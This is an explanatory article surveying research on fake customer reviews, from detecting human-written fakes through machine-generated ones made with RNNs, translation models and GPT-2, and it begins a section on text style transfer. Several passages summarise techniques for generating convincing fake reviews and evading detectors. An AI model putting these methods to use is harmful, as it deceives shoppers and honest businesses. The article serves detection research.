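# Fake customer reviews made by text style transfer and text generation, and the problem of detecting them

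## Fake reviews and how they were caught when people wrote them (2008 to 2016)

A fake review is a customer review that does not reflect a real experience of the product or service it describes. It may praise the business that ordered it or criticize a competitor. Fake reviews work because online shoppers cannot handle the goods and rely on earlier buyers' opinions. Until about 2016 a person had to write each one. Programs can now write them by text generation, which produces a review from scratch, or by text style transfer, which rewrites an existing passage in another tone or voice while trying to keep its content. Style transfer can turn one real review into twenty that seem to come from different customers.

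Research on detecting fake reviews began in 2008, with reviews that people had written. Researchers still use the datasets from 2008 to 2016 for testing. The main difficulty is still that readers can rarely tell whether a review is fake, which makes it hard to check a detector's results.

### Two separate questions

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, adopted a rule against fake reviews in 2024. According to NutraIngredients' *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024), the rule covers reviews by people who do not exist, people with no experience of the business, and people who misrepresent their experience. Under this rule, a guest who hated a hotel but took money to praise it has written a fake review, even though the stay was real.

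Some researchers define the term by opinion instead. *Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains* (Liu and Poesio, 2025) defines a fake review as one that does not reflect the reviewer's real opinion. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ on a review by someone who has never visited a hotel but sincerely believes it is excellent. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2019), a survey of research on deceptive writing, treats that case as deception too, because the reviewer implies first-hand knowledge that he lacks. Experience is the more useful test because readers want first-hand knowledge from a review.

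Who wrote the words is a different matter. A machine can word an honest review, and a person can type a lie.

| | A person wrote the words | A machine wrote or reworded them |
|---|---|---|
| **The review reflects a real experience** | Ordinary honest review | Polished review: a customer's own account, with the wording improved by a machine |
| **The review does not reflect a real experience** | Human-written fake review | Generated review, written from scratch; rewritten review, usually somebody else's review reworded |

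Real cases are messier than the table. If a customer gives a chatbot three facts about her dinner and posts the result, her review belongs in the top right cell, with genuine reviews written by machine, even though she chose none of the words. A detector of machine writing separates the columns, so it flags her review and passes a fake one typed by hand. A detector of fake reviews has to separate the rows, even though a genuine review and a fake one can be identical word for word.

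Platforms do not always separate the question of whether a reviewer was a real customer from the question of whether a machine wrote the review. Yelp, the US site for reviews of local businesses, requires first-hand experience and also forbids reviewers to write with outside AI tools. In 2025 its software filtered out nearly 500,000 reviews that showed signs of machine writing, some of them presumably from real customers.

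### What a detector can look at

A detector can draw on three kinds of evidence. The first is the text of the review, including its word choice, grammar, length and overlap with other reviews. The second is the behaviour of the account, such as how many reviews it posts in a day and how far its ratings differ from other reviewers'. *Detecting Product Review Spammers using Rating Behaviors* (Lim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2010) used this kind of evidence to identify spammers rather than individual fake reviews. The third is the network that links accounts to products. Graph-based detectors use it to find, for example, groups of accounts that all praise the same few obscure products, which looks suspicious even if each review reads well.

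### Copied reviews as a stand-in for fake ones

Jindal and Liu made the first study of the problem in *Opinion Spam and Analysis* (2008). They collected 5.8 million Amazon reviews by 2.14 million reviewers and sorted the spam into fake reviews, reviews that discuss only a brand, and posts that are not reviews, such as advertisements. They labelled 470 examples of the last two types by hand, and a classifier then separated those types from the rest almost perfectly. They could not reliably identify the fake reviews, even after reading a large number of reviews.

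Jindal and Liu needed another source of labels, so they looked for duplicate reviews. They split each review into pairs of adjacent words and, for every two reviews, divided the number of pairs found in both by the number found in at least one. They counted two reviews as duplicates if the result was 90% or more. They excluded repeats by the same user on the same product, since these can come from clicking the submit button twice. That left 55,319 reviews duplicated under different names or on different products, and they considered nearly all of these spam.

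Jindal and Liu then trained a classifier on reviews of manufactured goods such as electronics. They treated the 4,488 duplicates in that category as fake and about 218,500 other reviews as honest. The classifier used 36 features of the review, the reviewer and the product, including review length, star rating, the reviewer's average rating and the product's price. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen fake review above a randomly chosen honest one, which is 50% for guessing. The AUC was 78% with all the features and 63% with the text features alone.

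There is some evidence that a classifier trained on copied reviews could also find fakes that were not copies. Jindal and Liu looked at reviewers who had written several reviews of one brand, all of them well below the product's average rating. Of those reviews, 44% were in the tenth that the classifier scored as most suspicious, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

The classifier also put 69% of the reviews by Amazon's 100 top-ranked reviewers into the most suspicious tenth, and Jindal and Liu concluded that top-ranked reviewers are less trustworthy than bottom-ranked ones. They may be right, but the result is hard to interpret. In about 92% of the duplicates, the same account had posted the same text on different products, so the classifier had mostly learned to recognize accounts that copy their own reviews. People who write thousands of reviews have more occasion to reuse their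 own sentences, honestly or not.

The method also finds only copying. It misses a thoroughly rewritten review, because the new text no longer shares its word pairs with the original.

### Commissioned lies

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, objected that duplicates are unlikely to be typical of fake reviews and that ordinary plagiarism software can catch them anyway. They instead paid 400 American workers a dollar each to write fake reviews through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They asked the workers to imagine working in a hotel's marketing department and to write a realistic, positive review as if they had been guests. Each worker wrote one review, which gave 20 for each of 20 popular Chicago hotels. Collecting them took about two weeks.

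For comparison, the team took 400 five-star reviews of the same hotels from TripAdvisor, matched for length. They left out reviews by first-time reviewers, which seemed more likely to be fake. So they knew for certain that half of the collection was fake, and had good reason to believe the rest was genuine.

Three student volunteers each judged 160 of the reviews, half of them fake. They scored 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1%, and only the highest score was significantly better than chance. They hardly agreed with one another. They also took too many reviews to be genuine, a bias often found in research on lie detection.

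The judge who scored 56.9% shows why accuracy alone says little. Out of 160 reviews this student flagged just 19 as fake, and 15 of those really were. Three measures describe the result:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged reviews that deserved the flag: 15 of 19, or 79%.
- **Recall** is the share of all the fakes that the judge caught: 15 of 80, or 19%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of honest reviews that the judge flagged by mistake: 4 of 80, or 5%.

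Software did far better. Ott and colleagues trained several classifiers and tested them on hotels that had not appeared in training. A classifier that counted only parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, reached 73.0%. One that used a psychologists' dictionary of word categories, such as emotion or family, reached 76.8%. One that used the single words and word pairs in each review reached 89.6%, and adding the psychological categories raised this insignificantly, to 89.8%.

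Honest guests wrote more about the floor, the bathroom, the location and what was small. Paid writers used more superlatives, said "I" and "my" more often, and mentioned husbands, business trips and vacations. Ott and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to invent the layout of a room they have never seen.

A score near 90% may not mean that lying has a detectable style, because the fake and genuine reviews differ in more than honesty. Paid web workers wrote the fake ones for a dollar, with a 30-minute limit and a hotel website to work from, while travellers wrote the genuine ones unprompted after a stay. A classifier could score well by learning to tell the two groups of writers apart.

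### Yelp's filter as an answer key

Ground truth, meaning labels known to be correct, is scarce for fake reviews. People who write fakes do not announce it, human readers cannot supply the labels, and the platforms do not share their login records. Liu and Poesio sort the existing datasets into those that academics collected in the laboratory, those that academics commissioned from online workers, and those that contain genuine and fake reviews from real sites. Fornaciari, Cagnina and Rosso, in *Fake Opinion Detection*, note that most studies have no real-life ground truth to test against.

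Since 2005, Yelp has run software that moves suspicious reviews to a separate public list. Researchers can download tens of thousands of reviews and treat the filtered ones as fake and the rest as honest, as many studies have done. This lets them study real attempts at deception instead of commissioned ones. In *Fake It till you make it*, the economists Luca and Zervas (2016) used the filtered reviews as a proxy for fraud to study what drives restaurants to cheat.

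Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) tested the word-based method on Yelp reviews in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*. From about 64,000 reviews of Chicago hotels and restaurants, of which Yelp's filter had removed some 14%, they drew samples with equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews. They could reproduce the earlier result almost exactly on the commissioned reviews, but not on the Yelp reviews.

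| Reviews | Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned fakes against TripAdvisor reviews | Words and word pairs | 88.8% |
| Yelp restaurants, filtered against unfiltered | Words and word pairs | 67.8% |
| Yelp restaurants, filtered against unfiltered | Account behaviour | 82.8% |
| Yelp restaurants, filtered against unfiltered | Both | 86.1% |
| Trained on commissioned fakes, tested on Yelp hotels | Words and word pairs | 53 to 55% |

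The bottom row is the most damaging. A classifier that had learned from commissioned lies did little better than a coin toss on Yelp.

To find out why, Mukherjee and colleagues compared how often each word occurred in fake and honest reviews. In the commissioned collection, the fake and honest reviews used noticeably different vocabularies. On Yelp, the filtered reviews used nearly the same words as the unfiltered ones, at nearly the same rates, except for a small set that they overused, such as "price", "stay" and "comfort" for hotels. The researchers think the paid web workers wrote poor fakes because they knew little and had little at stake, while Yelp's real fakers know the field and take care to sound ordinary.

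Accounts with filtered reviews did behave differently from other accounts. Three quarters of them had posted six or more reviews in one day, while 90% of the other accounts had never posted more than three in a day. Accounts with filtered reviews also wrote shorter reviews, repeated themselves more, and gave ratings further from those that others gave the same business.

Yelp keeps its filter's method secret. If the filter relies on account behaviour, then behaviour will predict its decisions whether or not they are right. To address this problem, Mukherjee and colleagues left out features that filtering might have changed, such as friend counts and helpfulness votes. They also argued that honest customers seldom show the posting patterns that predicted filtering. This is reasonable support for the filter, but the 86% still measures agreement with Yelp's decisions, which may be wrong.

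The filter's judgments are also open to doubt. A critic quoted in Fortune's *Yelp's fake review problem* (2013) thought that a "huge number" of the filtered reviews were genuine. Singhal and Pacheco (2025), in *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness*, found that the software disproportionately sidelines reviews by less established users, who are not necessarily dishonest. Yelp itself calls the filtered reviews "not recommended", and its software weighs quality and level of detail as well as honesty. This category covered 17% of the roughly 22 million reviews Yelp received in 2025. Any study that treats filtered reviews as fake therefore has these problems in its labels.

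### Does lying leave a trace in style?

Gröndahl and Asokan asked whether any feature of writing indicates deception regardless of subject. They compared the cues that earlier studies had reported in laboratory lies, corporate email, dating profiles, fraudulent scientific papers and fake reviews. A few cues recurred, such as emotional language and a lack of detail, but the studies disagreed on others. Five linked deception to heavy use of "I" and similar words, and four linked it to light use.

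Both patterns have a plausible explanation, which is part of the problem. Someone who was never there may avoid the first person because they have nothing to tell, or use it more to sound like a witness. The use of emotional words also varies. Negative words were rarer in Ott's positive fakes than in honest reviews, but more common in a later collection of negative fakes, so the tone followed the writer's purpose and had little to do with the strain of lying. The amount of detail depends on who writes the fakes. In one study that the survey covers, web workers' fake reviews were vague, while experts' were full of specifics.

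Gröndahl and Asokan conclude in their survey that deception leaves no trace in style that holds across subjects. They allow that word-based detectors can help within a single domain, especially alongside data on user behaviour, but on the evidence to 2019 they rule out a general lie detector for text. They compared the findings of separate studies and did not run one classifier across all of them. The failed transfer from commissioned reviews to Yelp is a more direct test, and it supports the same conclusion. Gröndahl and Asokan recommend comparing the content of reviews with that of other reviews, since spammers tend to repeat themselves.

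### Why a good score can mean mostly false alarms

Nearly all the accuracy figures above come from collections in which half the reviews are fake. No working site looks like that, and the difference matters a great deal. Take a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and give it 10,000 reviews:

| Share of reviews that are fake | Fakes flagged | Honest reviews flagged | Precision |
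|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 94% |
| 10% | 800 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 64% |
| 2% | 160 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 25% |

The detector is the same in every row, but as fakes become rarer there are more honest reviews for it to flag by mistake. When 2% of reviews are fake, three out of four flagged reviews are honest. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. At 89.8% accuracy on both kinds of review, the best classifier of Ott and colleagues would wrongly flag about 10% of honest reviews. On a site where one review in ten is fake, slightly more than half of the reviews it flagged would be honest, supposing that it worked as well there as on its own test set. Mukherjee and colleagues saw a similar effect on Yelp. When they kept the site's natural mix of about 14% filtered reviews, their word-based classifiers had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall)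 of about 32 out of 100, against about 70 on balanced samples.

### Language models

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given what comes before. After "the staff were very", a model that has learned from hotel reviews gives "friendly" a high probability and "triangular" almost none. The simplest models count how often each word follows the one or two words before it in a large body of text, while modern ones learn far longer patterns. Multiplying the probabilities word by word gives a score for a whole passage, and Ott and colleagues used these scores to detect fake reviews. They built one model from honest reviews and one from commissioned fakes, then assigned each new review to the model that gave it the higher probability. With word pairs, this method was right 88.9% of the time. A language model can also generate new text in the style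 of its training text by picking a next word at random according to the probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating.

Detection is a different problem when a model writes the reviews. A model trained mostly on genuine reviews will imitate how genuine customers write, so Gröndahl and Asokan see no reason to expect the usual cues to human lying in its output. The deception is now about authorship, since readers assume a person wrote the review.

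## The first machine-written reviews (2016 to 2022)

Detection research before 2016 assumed that people wrote the fakes. Hovy (2016), in *The Enemy in Your Own Camp*, pointed out that human-written fakes are easier to detect, because people who write reviews for money save effort by following a pattern that software can learn. He built a program that forges reviews to test how detectors would perform if forgers used language technology too.

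### Word counts and invented customers

Hovy used about 121,000 British and American reviews from Trustpilot, a site where customers review online businesses, along with each reviewer's age and gender. He generated fake reviews with a language model that picked each word according to how often it had followed the previous six words in real reviews.

He built two versions. The plain version wrote a review and attached an age, a gender and a type of business at random. The sentences read smoothly, but the reviews often made no sense as a whole. One, labeled as a hotel review by a woman between 30 and 45, thanked a shop for matching a price on printer toner.

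The conditioned version invented the customer before the review. It drew a gender, then an age common for that gender on the site, then a type of business that such people review. It then chose words by the habits of similar customers:

P(profile and review) = P(gender) × P(age | gender) × P(category | gender, age) × P(word 1 | …) × P(word 2 | …) × …

The bar means "given", and each word's probability depends on the six words before it and on the whole profile.

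The detector was a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each feature. Hovy trained it on 10,000 real reviews and either 1,600 or 10,000 fakes. He tested it first with only words and short phrases as features, then with the profile added, including a measure of how well the words fitted the stated type of business. The table gives its F1 scores out of 100.

| Fakes per 10,000 real reviews | Evidence | Plain fakes, random profile | Conditioned fakes, matching profile |
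|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | Words | 87.9 | 88.3 |
| 1,600 | Words and profile | 92.4 | 88.9 |
| 10,000 | Words | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| 10,000 | Words and profile | 88.4 | 77.4 |

F1 depends on the mix of real and fake reviews, so the scores for 1,600 fakes and 10,000 fakes are not comparable. In the half-fake collection, adding the profile raised the detector's score on plain fakes by almost 16 points, because it exposed mismatches such as toner reviews filed under hotels. It added only two points on the conditioned fakes. With words alone, the detector did slightly better on the conditioned fakes than on the plain ones. The advantage of conditioning therefore came from matching the made-up customer to the review rather than from better prose.

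Hovy also asked 76 people on an online job site to judge 200 reviews, 100 real and 100 from the conditioned model. They answered "real" 87% of the time, and their F1 score was about 65, roughly what guessing would give. Someone who answered "real" at random 87% of the time would score about 64 at recognizing the real reviews. The 65 must also be for recognizing real reviews, because judges who called only 13% of the reviews fake could score at most about 41 at recognizing the fakes.

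The more a count-based model takes into account, the fewer examples it has of each combination, and the more it repeats its training text. Hovy had this problem and had to remove duplicates from the output.

### A network that wrote one character at a time

*Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* (Yao, Viswanath and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network instead of counts to write fake reviews. Crowdturfing means paying a crowd of online workers to post fake opinions. Earlier research put the price of a fake Yelp review at $1 to $10, and the average price in 20 advertisements the team sampled on a marketing forum was $19.60. Hired writers also tend to post at about the same time, which exposes the campaign. A program costs little per review and can post on any schedule. Neural networks of the time wrote long texts poorly, but the team expected them to manage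 reviews, which are short and keep to a few subjects.

They used a recurrent network, which reads a text one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it in a fixed set of numbers. At each step, theirs took in one character, updated the summary and gave every possible next character a score. Training adjusted the network so that its scores better predicted the character that actually came next. The training text was 617,000 five-star Yelp restaurant reviews, about 304 million characters, and training took about 72 hours on one machine. To write a review, the network started from a marker that opens a review and drew characters at random according to the scores until it drew the marker that ends one.

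A setting called the **sampling temperature** governs how scores become probabilities. If character k has the score o_k, its probability is

P(k) = exp(o_k / T) / Σ_j exp(o_j / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all characters j. Suppose there are only three characters, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%, and at 0.1 the top character wins practically every time. A low temperature therefore gives safe, repetitive text, and a high one gives variety and more mistakes. At 0.1 the network produced a one-star review containing the words "I was so disappointed that I was so disappointed". At 1.0 it praised a veggie burger with "It was so delicious that I didn't spell it!!"

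The network had no information about which restaurant a review was for, so a second program adapted the text by swapping nouns. It used WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, to find food words in real reviews of the target restaurant, and substituted them for food words in the generated text. In the team's example, a review praising a Japanese restaurant's sushi, salmon and ramen becomes one praising an Italian restaurant's asparagus, scallops and pasta. The swap changed at least one word in 98.4% of the reviews.

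### What the Yelp fakes got past

Yao and colleagues first tested whether software could detect their reviews. They collected 77 features of wording that earlier studies had found useful, such as sentence length and the shares of verbs and positive words. They trained a classifier on reviews that Yelp had filtered out and reviews it had left in place, then replaced the filtered reviews with machine-written ones, which made up about 12% of the collection.

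At a temperature of 1.0, the classifier had a precision of 18.48% and a recall of 58.37%. Flagging reviews at random would have given a precision of about 12%. If the test set had the same proportions of genuine and machine-written reviews as the whole collection, the classifier must have wrongly flagged about a third of the genuine ones. However, it had not been trained on any machine-written reviews. At low temperatures, the generated reviews differed more from real ones on the 77 features.

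A network trained on real reviews might just copy them. To check, the team ran 10,000 generated reviews through a plagiarism detector that measures how many short strings two texts share. They compared each review with the whole Yelp training set, which gave the detector its best chance of finding copies. At a cut-off that let 95% of real reviews pass, 96% of the machine-written reviews also passed. The overlap measure that Jindal and Liu used in 2008 would presumably have missed them too.

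The reader surveys covered 40 restaurants. In each survey, a worker on Mechanical Turk read a description of a restaurant and 20 reviews, then marked the reviews they thought were fake. Between zero and five of the 20 were machine-written. The team varied the temperature used to generate the reviews and collected 600 surveys, discarding six because the worker had not flagged a string of random characters. Readers did worst at a temperature of 0.7, with 40.6% precision and 16.2% recall.

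Yao and colleagues describe the reviews as largely indistinguishable from real ones, and readers did miss five out of six. But the precision figure suggests that readers could sometimes tell the difference. About one review in eight was machine-written, so random flags would have been right about 12.5% of the time. The figures work out to readers flagging about 16% of the machine-written reviews and about 3% of the genuine ones. Like Ott's student judges in 2011, they were reluctant to call a review fake, but when they did, they were right far more often than chance. Repetition bothered them more than spelling mistakes did, so they caught more of the low-temperature reviews.

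In a further round of surveys, workers rated how useful the reviews would be to a shopper on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the machine-written ones 3.15 and the genuine ones 3.28. They rated only reviews they had already taken for real, which leaves out the worst of the generated text. This is still the more worrying result, because a fake review works by informing a shopper's decision, and the workers thought these would do that.

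Scientific American's *Could AI Be the Future of Fake News and Product Reviews?* reported that Yelp's own filtering software had trouble with the fakes, but Yao and colleagues had tested only their own classifier, which had learned from Yelp's past decisions. Ryan's *Will AI mimicry ruin online user-generated reviews?* quotes Yelp's reply that its software "uses many signals beyond text-content alone". The objection is fair, because Yao and colleagues had deliberately ignored the reviewer's reputation, history, posting dates and network address, and Mukherjee and colleagues had found that account behaviour on Yelp was much better evidence than wording. A program can avoid the telltale burst of reviews by controlling when it posts, but it cannot create a past for a new account. Ben Zhao, one of the Chicago researchers, told Scientific American that the team knew of no case where anyone was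 using AI this way.

### Detecting the network by what it forgot

Such reviews are hard to detect because a generator can learn to imitate any feature that a detector can measure. Yao and colleagues therefore looked for a feature that would take a lot of computing power to imitate, and chose the errors caused by the network's limited memory. A network of fixed size loses information when it compresses 304 million characters into a limited set of numbers. Its grammar and choice of words can be good while the finer patterns of which character follows which are slightly wrong.

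Their detector consists of two networks. One learns from reviews already known to be machine-written, the other from real ones. Both then read a new review character by character, and the detector computes

score = average over all characters of log(P_machine / P_real)

where P_machine and P_real are the probabilities that the two networks gave to the character that actually came next. If the average is above zero, the detector labels the review machine-written. Ott and colleagues had sorted honest and commissioned reviews on the same principle, with word pairs instead of characters.

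When trained on 120,000 machine-written and 120,000 real reviews, the detector had over 98% precision and over 97% recall at every temperature. At a temperature of 1.0, its F1 score was 0.98. A classifier using the 77 wording features scored 0.55, even though this time it had also trained on the machine-written reviews. With only 1,000 known machine-written reviews, the character-based detector still scored 0.80. When trained on reviews written at a high temperature, it also worked on reviews written at lower ones, because varied text contains the common patterns as well as the rare ones.

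Half the reviews in these tests were machine-written. On a site where only 1% were, about two-thirds of the reviews the detector flagged would be human-written.

An attacker can make fake reviews harder to detect by using a bigger network, which loses less information. Yao and colleagues measured how much this helped and how much longer training took. Doubling a very small network, from 128 to 256 units, cut the detector's score by about 4% and lengthened training by 72%. Doubling a large one, from 1,024 to 2,048 units, cut the score by only 2.7% and made training more than five times as long. The site could also easily raise the detector's score by requiring longer reviews. A minimum of 300 characters, when the average was 483, raised the score from 0.80 to 0.86, enough to cancel out an earlier doubling of the network.

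The defence therefore relied on the assumption that training a network good enough to escape detection would cost attackers too much. The team's example was a network with 8,192 units trained on about 800 million words, 14 times as much text as they had used themselves, which they thought only the richest attackers could afford. Zhao was less confident in Scientific American, where he called looking for such flaws "just a short-term fix" because future models with more hardware and data would capture these properties too. The argument also depended on every attacker having to train a network from scratch, which stopped being true in 2019.

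### Keeping the review on topic

Training time turned out to be a weak barrier even before that. In *Stay On-Topic*, Juuti, Sun and colleagues (2018) produced more convincing reviews than the Chicago method with a tenth of the training time. They set out to fix that method's main weakness, which was that its reviews drifted off topic. A review meant for a Japanese restaurant in Las Vegas could mention an Italian one in Baltimore. Swapping nouns did not always help. When Juuti's team tried it, "garlic knots for breakfast" became "garlic knots for sushi".

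Juuti and colleagues treated writing a review as a translation problem. A translation system has one network that reads a sentence in the first language and another that writes it in the second. Their system learned from 2.9 million pairs of texts made from Yelp's public data. The input was a short line with a star rating, a restaurant's name, its city and state, and tags such as "Japanese", and the output was a real review of that restaurant. Once trained, the system could write a review of any restaurant from these details, with one model covering every star rating. Training took one night on an ordinary PC and about $1.30 of electricity, and writing a review took less than a second.

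Used in the ordinary way, the system was too predictable, and 43% of its sentences began with "Great food". The most probable wording works well for translation, but a convincing set of reviews needs variety. The team therefore made randomly chosen words less likely in each review and discouraged repetition. They also added occasional typing errors, because the system made fewer language mistakes than people do.

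Twenty American workers then judged 100 reviews each, knowing that about half were fake. They caught 50% of the fakes, and 57% of the reviews they marked as fake were fake, which is hardly better than guessing at random.

The more demanding test used 20 people with degrees and a background in computer science. They first practised on labelled examples, then looked at two sets of 30 short reviews, knowing that exactly four in each set were machine-written. They identified 20% of the reviews from the translation system and 61% of those from a copy of the Chicago network. Random picking would identify about 13%, and with only 20 participants the difference between 13% and 20% was not statistically significant.

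The 61% is far above the 16% that Yao and colleagues had measured for their own reviews. The Chicago team could not share its model or its output, so Juuti and colleagues rebuilt the network from the published description, and their copy may have been weaker. Juuti and colleagues' participants also had advantages that the Chicago readers lacked, including practice with feedback and knowing exactly how many reviews were fake. Either difference could explain the higher figure, and the study cannot separate their effects.

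Its findings on detectors have held up better than its reader figures. Juuti and colleagues trained one classifier to separate human reviews from those of the rebuilt Chicago network, and another to separate reviews that Yelp had filtered from those it had not. Neither identified the new reviews as fake, and the second classifier found them more similar to the reviews Yelp had not filtered. A classifier trained on the new reviews themselves reached an F-score of 97%, mostly by counting punctuation, pronouns and articles and by measuring readability. People could not see these differences in a single short review. Software could detect them after training on thousands of examples, but a site facing an unknown generator has no examples to train on. The researchers concluded that detecting unseen kinds of fake reviews was still an open problem.

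### GPT-2 and the attacker without skills

The Chicago and translation methods both needed someone able to train a network from scratch. GPT-2, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, removed that requirement. OpenAI had trained it on about 40 gigabytes of web text, more than a hundred times as much as the Chicago network's training data. TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release* described one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a modified version that could generate endless positive or negative product reviews. OpenAI was nervous about misuse, so it published the model in stages, smallest version first, as its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) explains.

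In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) tested what an attacker with little expertise could do by combining free programs. They used only the smallest version of GPT-2 and trained it further on millions of Amazon reviews and more than half a million Yelp reviews, so that it wrote like a customer. They then gave it a real review as a starting text and had it write 20 new ones. To remove those whose sentiment didn't match the original, they used BERT, another free language model, which they had adapted to tell positive from negative reviews with 96% accuracy. About two thirds of the generated reviews passed.

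The method keeps a review's sentiment but very little else. Given a complaint about a shop that would not take back a shirt with a hole in it, GPT-2 produced a complaint about a blouse and an extremely rude manager. Text style transfer, by contrast, is meant to keep the content and change the tone.

Eighty volunteers, about half of them native English speakers, rated the fluency of real and GPT-2 reviews on a scale from 1 to 5. The GPT-2 reviews scored higher than the real ones on Amazon (3.23 to 2.95) but lower on Yelp (3.30 to 3.49). Real customers' reviews are not especially fluent, so matching them is less impressive than it sounds.

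The volunteers also saw one real review among three fakes and picked the real one 25.9% of the time on Amazon and 28.3% on Yelp, where guessing would give 25%. The test showed only the first three sentences of each review, which removed some of the evidence, and most volunteers answered only ten questions. Even so, there were over a thousand answers in total, enough to make much skill unlikely.

Adelani and colleagues then tested three detectors that other groups had released. They reported the **equal error rate**, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine reviews it wrongly flags. Random guessing would give 50%.

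| Detector | What it does | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | Spots machine-written news | 40.7% |
| GLTR | Shows how predictable each word is to a language model | 38.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | Separates GPT-2's text from human text | 23.5% |
| All three combined | | 22.5% |

Even the detector made for GPT-2 wrongly flagged nearly one genuine review in four at that setting. The test used only 80 real and 160 fake reviews from each site. None of the detectors had been trained on these reviews, whereas Yao's and Juuti's teams had reached 97% or more with detectors trained on reviews from the same generator they were tested on. A platform facing an unknown attacker would have something closer to these off-the-shelf detectors, which were too inaccurate to use for deleting reviews.

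Machine-written reviews are hard to detect partly because they are short. For this reason, *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020), a survey of the field, used GPT-2's imitations of Amazon reviews as a hard test case. Its detector used RoBERTa, a language model that researchers adapt to classify texts rather than write them, and was trained on reviews from GPT-2's largest version. The survey also examined 100 machine-written reviews that the detector had taken for human. Four mentioned things unrelated to the product, an error that a person who knew the product might catch. The survey added that 90% accuracy might not be enough against someone who can generate text in bulk.

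### People against a trained classifier

In *Creating and detecting fake reviews of online products*, Salminen and colleagues (2022) took real Amazon reviews from a collection published in 2018, generated an equal number with GPT-2, and adapted RoBERTa to tell the two apart. They also asked people recruited online to do the same task. According to *Mitigating Human and Computer Opinion Fraud via Contrastive Learning* (2023), the classifier was right 96% of the time, while the people did not do significantly better than chance. Anshuman, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimized Machine Learning Classifier for Detecting Fake Reviews Using Extracted Features*, put the human accuracy at 55%. This is in line with four earlier studies listed in *Combat AI With AI* (2023), which covered fakes of various kinds and found human accuracies between 52% and 65%.

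The comparison was not quite even, because the classifier was trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same generator, while most readers have never seen one. It shows that GPT-2's text still differed from human text in regular ways in 2022, and that people did not notice these differences unaided.

Researchers have kept using the dataset since the study because labelled fake reviews are scarce. Liu and Poesio describe generated reviews as one proposed remedy for the shortage, intended to resemble real fakes more closely than the reviews crowd workers are paid to write. A researcher who generates a review also knows for certain that no customer wrote it.

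The human half of the collection by Salminen and colleagues consists of ordinary Amazon reviews, some of which may be fake reviews that someone was paid to write. A classifier trained on this collection therefore learns to detect machine writing rather than fake reviews. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach note in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* that Salminen and colleagues set out to collect fake reviews but ended up with a collection of AI-generated text. Papers on fake review detection that use the collection often blur this distinction.

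### A 95.4% score on 2019's text

Late in 2025, Anshuman and colleagues reported 95.4% accuracy in detecting machine-written reviews. They used Salminen's 40,432 reviews, half written by people and half by GPT-2, so the result doesn't show how well their method detects reviews written by today's models.

The method counts words, phrases, character strings and punctuation in each review, which gives 13,539 features. An optimization procedure modelled on how hawks hunt cuts these to 1,368. Four classifiers then make predictions, and a fifth combines them. The most useful features included superlatives such as "amazing" and "perfect", and runs of exclamation marks. These patterns come from one model with one kind of training, and other models may not share them. Anshuman and colleagues acknowledge that their system may not work on text from newer models.

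The score for GPT-2 is also inflated. Before splitting the reviews into training and test portions, the researchers ran a balancing and cleaning step that removes "noisy" examples, typically those that resemble examples of the opposite class. This left 21,905 of the 40,432 reviews. Exactly half of the original collection was machine-written, but only 37% of the test portion was. If the rest of the cleaned collection had the same proportions, the cleaning discarded about three fifths of the GPT-2 reviews, probably the ones that looked most human. A live site couldn't remove these difficult cases in advance, because doing so requires the labels that the detector is supposed to supply. A fair test would have set the test reviews aside first and cleaned only the training portion.

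In a test of 3,286 reviews, the system wrongly flagged 90 of the 2,063 written by humans, a false positive rate of about 4.4%, and missed 61 of the 1,223 generated by GPT-2. The test reviews were easier to classify than those a site would have, and GPT-2 is now seven years old.

Newer test sets help only partly. Schäfer and colleagues built one from about 78,000 reviews by six recent models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, and adapted RoBERTa to it. The adapted model had an F1 score of 99.98% on held-out reviews from the same collection, but its score dropped on RAID, a public benchmark of machine-written text that includes news, Reddit posts and film reviews.

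## Text style transfer and the warnings that came with it (2017 to 2026)

Text style transfer rewrites existing text, unlike the generators of 2016 to 2022, which wrote new text. Researchers wanted it for jobs such as making an email more polite or a medical leaflet easier to read. They did much of their testing on customer reviews, and by 2020 a survey of the field had warned that dishonest sellers could use the technique.

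### Why reviews became the test material

*A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as turning a text x in style s₁ into a text x′ in a different style s₂ while preserving the content that does not depend on style. (Sourabrata Mukherjee, who led this survey in Prague, is not the Mukherjee who studied Yelp's filter.) An example in *Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee and Dušek, 2024) turns "Shut up! the video is starting!" into "Please be quiet, the video will begin shortly."

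Style transfer would be ordinary machine translation if there were enough pairs of sentences with the same content in two styles. One of the few such collections pairs lines from Shakespeare's plays with modern versions from a study guide, and another pairs informal sentences from Yahoo Answers with formal versions that paid workers wrote. Most styles have no such pairs. Reviewers, for example, don't normally write both a positive and a negative version of the same review. Researchers therefore usually work with two unpaired sets of text, one for each style.

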